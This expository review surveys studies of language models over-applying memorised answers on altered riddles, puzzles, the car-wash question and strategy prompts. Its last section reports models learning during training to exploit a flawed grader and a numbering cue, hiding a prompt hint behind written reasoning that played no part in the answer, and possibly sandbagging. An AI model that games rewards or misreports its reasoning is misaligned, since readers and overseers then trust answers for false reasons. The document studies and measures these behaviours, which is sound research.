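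Newer and larger models did not generally do better on the altered riddles. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the nine models tested was a leading system of late 2026.

The comparison with people is uneven because most of the human participants had no remembered answer to suppress. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, which removed only 8 of 600. The participants' 80.5% shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but Luchins's results suggest that some people who do know them would do worse.

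### Famous puzzles made easy

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did the same with 97 well-known logic and maths puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They changed each puzzle just enough to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the originals involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the other by 2, which shifts their remainders when divided by 3 in the same way. The remainders start out different (1, 0 and 2), so they always stay different. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the numbers would be 45, 0 and 0, which all have remainder 0.

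The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the same as the number of yellow ones, so the two colours can pair off and every chameleon becomes maroon. OpenAI's o1 never mentioned this pairing. It answered yes only after working through the argument about remainders and finding that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. The gap was smallest for o3, which got 87.6% of the puzzles and 74.2% of the unpuzzles right, and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 79.4% and 17.5%. Four people also checked eight models' written solutions for material that belonged to the original puzzle. They found it in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and in 22 of those o1 gave a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly. They found it in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, 20 of which were wrong for the same reason.

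For example, a famous question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely because it includes every case of the second. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. o1 explained the original problem correctly but wrongly concluded that she was more likely to be a bank teller.

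To check whether the models could handle the simpler logic at all, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to a new setting. The chameleons became football supporters who switch to a third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 64 problems:

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
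| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. Most models still missed at least three in ten of the problems in their new form, so the wording did not cause all of the errors.

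Malek and colleagues' test design probably exaggerates both effects. The unpuzzle writers were told to check that large models still got each puzzle wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. The low scores therefore show that such failures are easy to find, but not how often a randomly altered puzzle would cause one. For the new settings, the researchers had a model rewrite each problem and kept the version only if the same model could solve it. That favours o1 and the Gemini Flash model that did the rewriting. It doesn't directly explain GPT-4o's 19-point gain, although the selection may have made the rewritten problems easier for every model.

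In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with new answers. They report that the best models scored nearly perfectly on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%) and GPT-4o (29.5%). Five small open-weight models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. All eleven models are old by late-2026 standards.

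Some of the errors depend on which answer the researchers chose to accept. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The accepted answer is that the dog is bald. The marking instructions counted any other explanation as wrong, even a plausible one such as a frozen river, though the puzzle's mention of a hot day counts against that one. The researchers later rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers.

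The same weakness appears in simple school problems in Chinese. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) paired 158 problems with versions that changed one crucial condition, and reported a gap of about 60% between scores on the original and changed versions for leading models of the time, including a version of o1.

### The car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the distance, which stands out in the question, while the need for the car is unstated.

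The question resembles many others about whether to walk somewhere nearby, and "walk" is a good answer to most of them. This question has no famous original that the models could have memorised, so answering "walk" is closer to a cue-based shortcut than to a memorised solution.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested how the distance and the unstated constraint combine. They asked seven open-weight models about a car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked similar questions about a coffee shop, where no car is needed. Instead of reading the models' replies, they measured the probability of each answer and calculated

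s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means that the model favours walking. For the car wash, s fell gradually as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop. If the need for the car had determined the model's choice, s would have been negative at every distance. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, s was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, which still means a preference for walking of more than 99%. The model began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car had an effect, but at short range the distance outweighed it.

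Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question at 100 metres. Its s also fell with distance, but from a lower start. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly favoured walking (s = 0.9, or about 71%), so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to reverse the preference. Its answers to the original question are weak evidence that it understood the problem, because on a wider set of everyday questions where some object had to be at the destination, it was right only 32% of the time, the second-lowest score among 14 models.

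Those questions came from a collection of 500 prompts about different kinds of unstated constraint. The 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy when a constraint applied. They did well when, for example, the nearby shop didn't offer the service, but averaged only 61.5% when the object had to be present. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading cue became weaker, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

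### Correct answers for the wrong reason

A model can get the car-wash question right by always recommending the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions in which changing a few words removes the constraint. For example, replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp makes the easy option the right one. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the judges largely agreed.

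The table shows how often each model respected the constraint when it applied, and how often it acted as if there were a constraint when there wasn't. Selectivity is the first rate minus the second. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity | Object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
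| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | |

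Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint in this test, but it applied one in 18% of its answers where none existed. Every model in the table over-applied constraints more often than it missed them. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the pairs were selected using the same people's ratings.

The strongest models in the table had largely overcome the original failure by July 2026, when Li and colleagues collected the answers. But GPT-5.4 still chose correctly less than half the time when an object had to be at the destination. The ten models did not include the leading systems of late 2026. Li and colleagues note that the viral question may have entered some models' training data. A model that has memorised "drive" as the answer to car-wash questions might then recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there.

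### What warnings and longer reasoning change

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a long prompt meant to stop models from using remembered solutions. They told the models to read the puzzle twice, list the information given, work step by step and check the answer, without using outside knowledge, memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the puzzle did not state. Accuracy on the altered puzzles rose from 49.7% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the open-weight models, and from 26.8% to 36.9% for InternLM, which gained the most. The other three open-weight models gained 5 or 6 points. The commercial models improved by about 10%, so even the best of them would have missed roughly three altered puzzles in ten.

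The gain can't be credited to the warning alone, because the prompt also asked for more careful work. The researchers report that the instructions and the bans worked better together than separately. They also say they added rules in response to mistakes they saw during development, so the prompt may work less well on other kinds of puzzles.

A structured prompt had a much larger effect on the car-wash question, but the effect was much weaker when the prompt was part of a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 attempts when given only a structured reasoning prompt called STAR. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a real application, it recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another. With the second version, 7 responses mentioned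 that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those recommended driving.

The 100 successes all came from one question, so they can't show whether the prompt made the model more selective. Li and colleagues tested this with other prompts on their matched pairs, asking four models to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, with a rise of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. It missed constraints about as often as before and detected nonexistent ones 5 percentage points more often.

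Another prompt backfired. It told the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, then check whether their answer would still work. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 over-applied constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. The encouraging prompt in the arithmetic experiments had a similar effect.

Stating the constraint outright worked better for the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" improved Llama 4 Scout's choices by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric did. This fix has limited practical use, because a user who knows which fact the model will miss has little need for its advice.

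Extended reasoning seems to help more than most of these prompts, although the evidence comes mainly from comparing different models. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed and failed on only 3 that GPT-4o solved. The advantage was less clear for the other companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33 that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed but failed on 18 that Flash solved, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 37 and 25. The models in each pair differ in more than their reasoning, so the test can't show how much reasoning contributed.

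Reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. In the test of unpuzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 17 points lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that understand an unusual condition, then override it in favour of a familiar solution. A long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to notice that a puzzle has changed, but also more chances to disregard the change after noticing it.

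### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

People often misquote riddles, so a model that receives a slightly wrong version of a famous one might reasonably assume the user made a mistake and answer the version they probably meant. If nine out of ten near-copies of a riddle were misquotations, this would usually be the better choice.

Some test items invite this reading. One of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles has three ants on the corners of a triangle that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks how likely any two are to collide. The intended answer is zero, since all the ants walk the same way. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random, and the answer is 3/4. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the original answer. That is a sensible guess given the odd wording. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* lists "Input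 Distrust" as one of three patterns in which models depart from the stated conditions.

Several altered riddles also keep the question "How is that possible?" Nobody would normally ask how someone with 10 peaches could lose 3 and have 7 left, so it makes sense to look for a catch. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that expecting a trick is rational if riddle-like questions usually contain one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this question needs a trick. That describes the errors fairly, but whether the habit would serve users badly overall depends on how often people ask altered riddles on purpose.

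The misprint explanation fits other cases poorly. Nothing in the question about Linda looks like a mistake, and o1 did not say it was correcting one. The car-wash question had no well-known original to restore when it first spread, and most of the pairs in CORE-100 describe ordinary errands. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also banned "standard" interpretations in their prompt, which should have discouraged such corrections, yet most of the errors remained.

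Models do worse on altered versions of riddles they remember well, and better when an easy puzzle moves to a new setting. These results are the most direct evidence of memorised answers, but they would also be expected if models took the altered wording for a misprint, since a model has to remember the original to make that mistake. A more informative test would be to tell the model that the wording is exactly as intended and ask it to restate the question before answering. If it restated the altered version correctly and then gave the original answer, it would be very unlikely to have assumed a misprint. The prompt should also let the model mention the famous version, which Fascendini and colleagues discouraged by asking for one definitive answer. For example, the model could reply that the cowboy simply stayed from Friday to Monday, and note that Friday is the horse in the usual riddle.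 This would help users whichever version they meant.

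## Does naming a strategy in the prompt improve the solution?

Telling a model how to work has led to large gains in some experiments and complete failures in others. Such a prompt might fail for at least three reasons. If the model lacks the skill to carry out the strategy, stronger models should benefit more. If the instruction displaces a better method, it should do the most harm where the model already does well without it. If the strategy doesn't suit the problem, the same instruction should help a given model on some problems and hurt it on others.

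### Guidance taken from successful solutions

Some of the largest gains appear in Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. The researchers collected about 170,000 pieces of written reasoning from 16 text models. GPT-4.1 then labelled the passages with 28 elements of reasoning, such as picking out relevant facts, breaking a problem into parts and checking a step. To find the elements that went with success, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

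log[p(element, correct) / (p(element) · p(correct))] / −log p(element, correct)

For example, suppose an element appears in half of all solutions and 60% of solutions are correct. If the element and correctness were unrelated, they would occur together 30% of the time and the score would be zero. If they occur together 36% of the time, the score is log(0.36/0.30) / −log(0.36), or about 0.18.

For each type of problem, the researchers built a sequence of up to seven elements. They started with the element most associated with success among those that opened correct solutions, then followed the highest-scoring transitions. On diagnosis problems, the sequence began with picking out the relevant facts, but models most often began by deriving an answer straight away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into written instructions, which the researchers put before the problem. For dilemmas, the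 instructions were to identify the competing positions, generate possible resolutions and work out where each would lead.

Li and colleagues tested this guidance on 15 open-weight models, with 50 problems of each type per model. Ill-structured problems, such as dilemmas, have unclear goals or several defensible answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and groups the models by their accuracy without guidance.

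| | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | −4.0 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 | −6.0 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −7.2 |

The strongest of the 15 models were three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, OpenThinker-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. None of the 15 was a leading system of late 2026.

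The gain on dilemmas is hard to interpret because dilemmas, like other problems without a checkable answer, were judged by comparison. GPT-4.1 compared each response to such problems with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Claude wrote the guidance from the problem type and the sequence, so it couldn't reveal the answer to a particular dilemma. But it could have made responses more like Claude's, for example by encouraging the same way of setting out both sides. The gain on well-structured problems is smaller, at 5.9 points, but it is more reliable evidence because most of those problems have a definite answer.

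The gains also don't show that the particular sequence mattered, because any instruction to plan before answering might have helped. Swapping the guidance for dilemmas with the guidance for design problems would test this.

### Can the model carry out the strategy?

Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models lost accuracy because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding. The overall trend fits this explanation, and the two smallest models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, lost the most (9.5 and 13.1 points). But Olmo-3-7B-Think, which was in the weakest group, gained 6.7 points, more than four of the five strongest models did. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, also in the weakest group, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones. A general inability to follow plans can't explain both results.

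A strategy also takes more skill to use when it leaves out more steps. Liang and colleagues call a strategy executable for a model if giving it to that model makes a correct answer more likely. They point out that people often write strategies concisely and leave implicit some steps that a model may be unable to fill in.

Suppose a square sits inside a right triangle with legs 3 and 4, with one corner at the right angle and the opposite corner on the hypotenuse. The hint "look for similar triangles" works well for a solver who notices that the small triangle above the square has the same shape as the whole. If the square's side is s, then (4 − s)/s = 4/3, so s = 12/7. The hint "use coordinates" takes less insight. With the legs along the axes, the hypotenuse has the equation x/3 + y/4 = 1. The square's corner on the hypotenuse is at (s, s), so s/3 + s/4 = 1, which again gives s = 12/7. A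 solver that handles equations reliably but often misses the small triangle will do better with the second hint.

In the experiments with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, procedural strategies such as setting up coordinates or splitting a problem into cases often worked better when they came from model-written solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation of the results, that human-style hints help most when one change of viewpoint simplifies the problem, and procedural hints when many explicit steps remain.

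They also built a system that predicts which strategies a given model can use. To train it, they let the model attempt each problem several times with a strategy and estimated its chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Three successes in four attempts give a strategy a score of 4/6, or about 0.67, which is lower than 0.75 to allow for the small number of attempts. This score alone doesn't show that the strategy helped, since a model that nearly always solves the problem unaided will score highly even with a useless hint. A better test is whether the chosen strategies raise accuracy on new problems. With up to five strategies per problem, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, both since superseded, gained about 4 to 13 points on a 2025 competition and 2 to 5 points on a harder set. The competition has only 30 problems, so a 13-point gain is about four more problems solved.

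A model can also write the strategy itself. In Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *StrategyBench*, Qwen3-8B read three solved examples of a task and wrote down a general strategy. Qwen3-4B then applied that strategy to new questions without seeing the examples. These are the percentages of correct answers, compared with answering directly from the examples and with chain-of-thought prompting:

| Type of task | Examples only | Strategy only | Chain of thought | Strategy and chain of thought |
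|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 34 | 16 | 57 | 70 |
| Logic | 11 | 39 | 43 | 55 |
| Language | 4 | 22 | 19 | 36 |
| Spatial | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Procedural | 1 | 1 | 20 | 26 |
| Finding a rule | 1 | 17 | 29 | 41 |

On numerical tasks, replacing the examples with a strategy cut accuracy by more than half. But adding a strategy to chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 57% to 70%, so at least some of the strategies must have been useful. The model seems to have needed to work through the steps to apply them. Where scores were near 1%, some answers may have failed for a simpler reason, such as the wrong format.

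More detailed strategies also worked better. When the model wrote its strategy from 30 examples instead of one, accuracy rose from 17% to 25%, although the strategies became more repetitive. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra detail, which fits the idea that models have difficulty with steps left implicit. However, the strategies based on 30 examples may have worked better because they were more accurate.

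A larger model didn't necessarily apply strategies better. Qwen3-4B answered 18 to 21% of questions correctly, depending on which model had written the strategy, while the larger Qwen3-8B answered 15 to 18% correctly with the same strategies. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't fully distinguish a bad strategy from poor execution. They tested only Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, far from the leading systems of late 2026.

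### Did the model already have a better method?

On logic problems, the guidance from successful solutions lowered average accuracy in all three groups of models, including the strongest. Lack of skill explains this drop less well, because the strongest models could use similar guidance on other problems. Their usual approach to logic may have worked better than the one in the instructions.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for efficiency rather than a fixed sequence of steps. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, none of them a leading system of late 2026, wrote programs for 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and packing, which require searching through many possible arrangements. The baseline prompt asked for a correct program. The other also asked for heuristics that reduce the search, such as tighter limits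 on the answer or a better order for trying possibilities.

The models wrote each program in three ways. In plain Python, they had to design the whole search. In the other two, they described the problem to OR-Tools, an existing solver, through either Python or the modelling language MiniZinc. The table shows the percentage of test cases solved correctly within 256 seconds, first with the baseline prompt and then with the request for heuristics.

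| | Plain Python | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4 → 63.0 | 70.2 → 71.1 | 52.2 → 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 → 64.0 | 71.6 → 72.2 | 54.4 → 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1 → 29.5 | 43.9 → 36.5 | 30.0 → 26.9 |

The programs rarely became much faster. Median speed-ups were 3 to 12%, and in the two Python versions, 40 to 63% of the cases that both programs solved took longer with heuristics. If the prompt made no difference, about half would take longer, so this looks more like a lack of improvement than a general slowdown.

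These averages hide large changes on individual problems. In an anti-magic square, the rows, columns and diagonals must all have different sums, and the sums must be consecutive numbers. GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline program tried every arrangement of small squares and swapped numbers at random in larger ones. Its heuristic version dropped the exhaustive search and directed 85% of the swaps at lines whose sums were wrong, which can trap the search in a nearly correct square that no small change will fix. The share of cases solved fell from 82.6% to 8.7%. The exhaustive search covered only small squares, so the more selective swaps probably caused most of the fall.

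In that case a worse method clearly replaced a better one, but the prompt may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues compared one program per prompt for each combination of model, problem and way of writing the problem, and a single flawed program can fail on dozens of cases. Another wording of the baseline prompt might also have produced a different program. Repeated runs with several wordings would show how often a request for heuristics causes such failures.

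A lack of skill better explains DeepSeek's losses. In 19 of its Python programs for OR-Tools, it used techniques such as trying to set tighter limits on the answer, and correctness fell by an average of 6.7 points. GPT-5.3-Codex did the same in 11 programs, and correctness rose by 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues report that GPT's limits were usually valid, while DeepSeek's more often lacked proof.

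A model's default strategy can also be wrong. In one problem, a purchaser must buy goods in several cities at the lowest total cost and may skip cities with nothing worth buying. With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek both wrote OR-Tools programs that forced the purchaser to visit every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem. As with the altered riddles, the models over-applied a memorised strategy without being asked to use one. A prompt that steered them away from the default could help in such cases.

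### Prompts that change little

Strategy instructions may fail even when they address a real weakness. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grid puzzles. In one, Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges, no bridges cross and all the islands are linked. When the researchers started DeepSeek-V3.2 on a wrong sequence of moves, its accuracy fell by 20.8 points, so committing too early to a bad path was a plausible target for a prompt.

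They then tried 11 prompt conditions, including worked examples, instructions to plan and demonstrations of how to recover from a mistake. None did significantly better than the baseline on the hard puzzles, and most did worse. Longer prompts tended to do worst. The benchmark has only 50 hard Bridges puzzles, and the margin of error on DeepSeek's 40% baseline is about 13 points, so some of the prompts could still help modestly.

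Changing how the puzzle was written helped more. Replacing the drawn grid with rows of comma-separated numbers raised DeepSeek's accuracy on Bridges by 17.3 points on average across difficulty levels, but lowered its accuracy on another puzzle, Undead, by 26 points. In a separate test on the hard Bridges puzzles, tools that kept track of the board and reported the remaining constraints raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, or five more puzzles out of 50.

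Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid. Without a strategy prompt, DeepSeek typically labelled the islands, listed possible connections and wrote equations for the number of bridges. That is already a reasonable plan, and telling the model to plan does not help it read the grid. They also suggest that the model's long reasoning affects its answers more than strategy instructions in the prompt do. That could explain why the prompts did not help, but not why many of them lowered accuracy.

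Demonstrating a strategy without naming it may have even less effect. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave people and models Sudoku and Minesweeper puzzles with several valid moves and asked for one. In the strategy-primer condition, solvers also received a second, single-solution puzzle that the researchers expected to favour certain answers to the first. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than most in this field but behind the leading systems of late 2026.

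The researchers used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share, to measure how much the primer changed the mix of answers. If three answers have shares of 70, 20 and 10% without the primer and 60, 30 and 10% with it, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. The primer had almost no effect on the models' answers. Highlighting some cells or reflecting the board changed the answers much more, though neither altered which answers were valid.

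The models may have failed to recognise the demonstrated strategy, or they may have recognised it but used another. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it records only the chosen answer. It also provides little evidence about whether naming a strategy would improve accuracy, since the models could solve the puzzles reliably anyway. Still, the result resembles GPT-4's failure to use the radiation story on the factory problem until a hint pointed to the story.

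### A strategy that doesn't fit the problem

One program in Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how a shortcut can fail even when the model carries it out without a mistake. Given a list of bus drivers' shifts, each covering certain pieces of work, the program must cover all the work with as few shifts as possible. The input includes a lower bound on the number of shifts needed.

GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline MiniZinc program searched for the smallest number of shifts that worked, allowing any number from the lower bound upwards. The heuristic version fixed the number at the lower bound and searched for any selection of exactly that size. A comment in the code called the bound the "known optimal cardinality", meaning the smallest possible number of shifts.

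Suppose that there are six pieces of work and that no shift covers more than three. At least two shifts are necessary, so the lower bound is 2. But the available shifts cover only these combinations:

- pieces 1, 2 and 3
- pieces 3, 4 and 5
- pieces 4 and 5
- piece 6

No two of these shifts cover all the work. The baseline program would find a solution using the first, third and fourth shifts. The heuristic version would look only at pairs and find no solution. In the actual test, the share of cases solved fell from 75% to 8.3%.

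The code did what the comment described, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain this failure. The new method replaced a better one, but it was worse only because it wrongly assumed that the lower bound always equalled the true minimum. If that had been true, the same program would have been correct and probably faster. The bound's name in the input, "min_num_shifts", may have contributed to the mistake, since it could easily refer to the answer.

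The testing process could not catch the error either. Wang and colleagues let the models revise their programs up to four times, but the feedback covered only whether a program ran, produced output in the right format and finished in time, not whether its answers were right. The fixed number of shifts appeared in the program's final revision. Such substitutions were rare, with only two among GPT-5.3-Codex's 98 MiniZinc programs, but they cut correctness by an average of 33.4 points.

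A heuristic also helped GPT-5.3-Codex on another problem, in which a knight must visit every square of a chessboard once and return to its starting square. When the prompt asked for heuristics, the model used an old rule of thumb that moves the knight to the square with the fewest onward moves. If this produced a complete tour, the model made the solver follow it. The share of cases solved rose from 6.7% to 56.7%.

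Both programs restricted the solver to a guess, but the knight program first checked that its guess was a complete tour. This made the restriction safe, because any complete tour is a correct answer. The bus-driver program restricted the solver to the lower bound without checking that a solution existed there. A safer version would start at the lower bound and add one shift at a time until the solver found a solution. In the example, the solver would find no solution with two shifts and then find one with three, which must be the minimum because two had been ruled out.

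## Can a prompt invite an unwanted shortcut, and can training confine it to that prompt?

The bus-driver program attempted the problem but failed because it treated a guess as a fact. A model can also skip the task entirely by copying an answer that the prompt happens to contain, or by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. These are cue-based shortcuts, and a prompt can invite them even when nobody wants them.

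### A suggested answer in the prompt

In the simplest test, researchers add a suggestion to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and compare the model's answers with and without it. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. Suppose a model chooses C on 20 of 100 questions without the suggestion. With the suggestion, it chooses C on the same 20 and on 40 more. Only the 40 changed answers count, because the model chose C on the other 20 without the suggestion. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, the model disclosed the influence a quarter of the time.

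Turpin, Michael and colleagues published an early study of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in 2023. According to the summary by Wang, Alazali and Zhong in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models' written reasoning could depend on cues in the prompt or on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

Following a suggestion can be reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence and someone who can't solve a problem might sensibly defer to it. The harm comes when the model writes out a derivation that played no part in its answer, because a reader who checks the derivation will trust the answer for the wrong reason.

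In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the professor sentence before difficult maths problems and questions about computer code. The suggested answer was always correct. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, all far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. They counted a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it.

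This definition probably includes some honest solutions too. If a model solves a problem half the time and the hint has no effect, it will still succeed with the hint and fail without it in a quarter of paired attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also used implicit hints, which no sentence in the prompt points out. In the maths version, each question was numbered with its answer, so question 42 had the answer 42. The original models did not pick up this pattern, but reinforcement learning on such questions taught them to use it. Qwen2.5-3B then did badly when the researchers removed the number or made it misleading. In another experiment, the flaw was in the marking, which rewarded any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one, and the models learned to exploit this during training.

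### Detecting an answer that comes too early

A model that works a problem out should become sure of its answer gradually, while one that copies the answer may be sure from the start. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues cut off the written reasoning after each step and inserted a marker that makes the model answer immediately. They then calculated its confidence from the probabilities p of every possible next token:

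confidence = Σ p log p

The result is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about −1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. In a plot of confidence against progress through the reasoning, a large area under the curve means that the model settled on an answer early.

The table shows how well this area separated shortcut responses from faithful ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response has a larger area than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

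| Model | Maths, professor hint | Maths, implicit hint | Code, professor hint | Code, implicit hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

When GPT-4o judged only the written reasoning on the hinted maths problems, it had lower F1 scores (0.59 to 0.66) than the confidence method (0.73 to 0.90). F1 combines the share of shortcuts that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If half the responses were shortcuts, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67, so GPT-4o may have been of little use. The comparison somewhat favours the confidence method, though, because the researchers tuned its threshold to give the best F1 on a separate set of responses.

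Early confidence doesn't prove that a model used a hint, because the model may have memorised the answer. For example, a model that has memorised 5,050 as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 will also be confident early. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult maths problems, which makes recall less likely in their data, but on ordinary questions the method could misclassify recalled answers as copied ones.

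The researchers also asked the model whether its answer would pass. Qwen2.5-3B usually reported less confidence in its shortcut answers than in its faithful ones, which the researchers interpret as sandbagging, or deliberately understating its ability. A simpler explanation is that the low confidence may have been accurate, since the shortcut answers came, by definition, from problems the model got wrong without the hint. On code questions with the professor hint, this self-report scored 0.135 on the scale in the table. Reversing it would give 0.865, well above the confidence method's 0.64. But the direction varied between experiments, so a user couldn't know in advance whether to reverse it.

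### Do cues make the written steps matter less?

Wang and colleagues trained very small models from scratch to study how a model comes to ignore its own written steps. The models learned chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. In one run, the researchers replaced a number with a random one in 10% of the middle steps but only 1% of the questions. The model first learned to calculate the answer from the middle step, which made it right about 90% of the time. With more training, it learned to calculate the answer directly from the question and reached about 99%, and its answers no longer depended on the step it had written. It learned to bypass the step without any hint to copy, because the question was more reliable.

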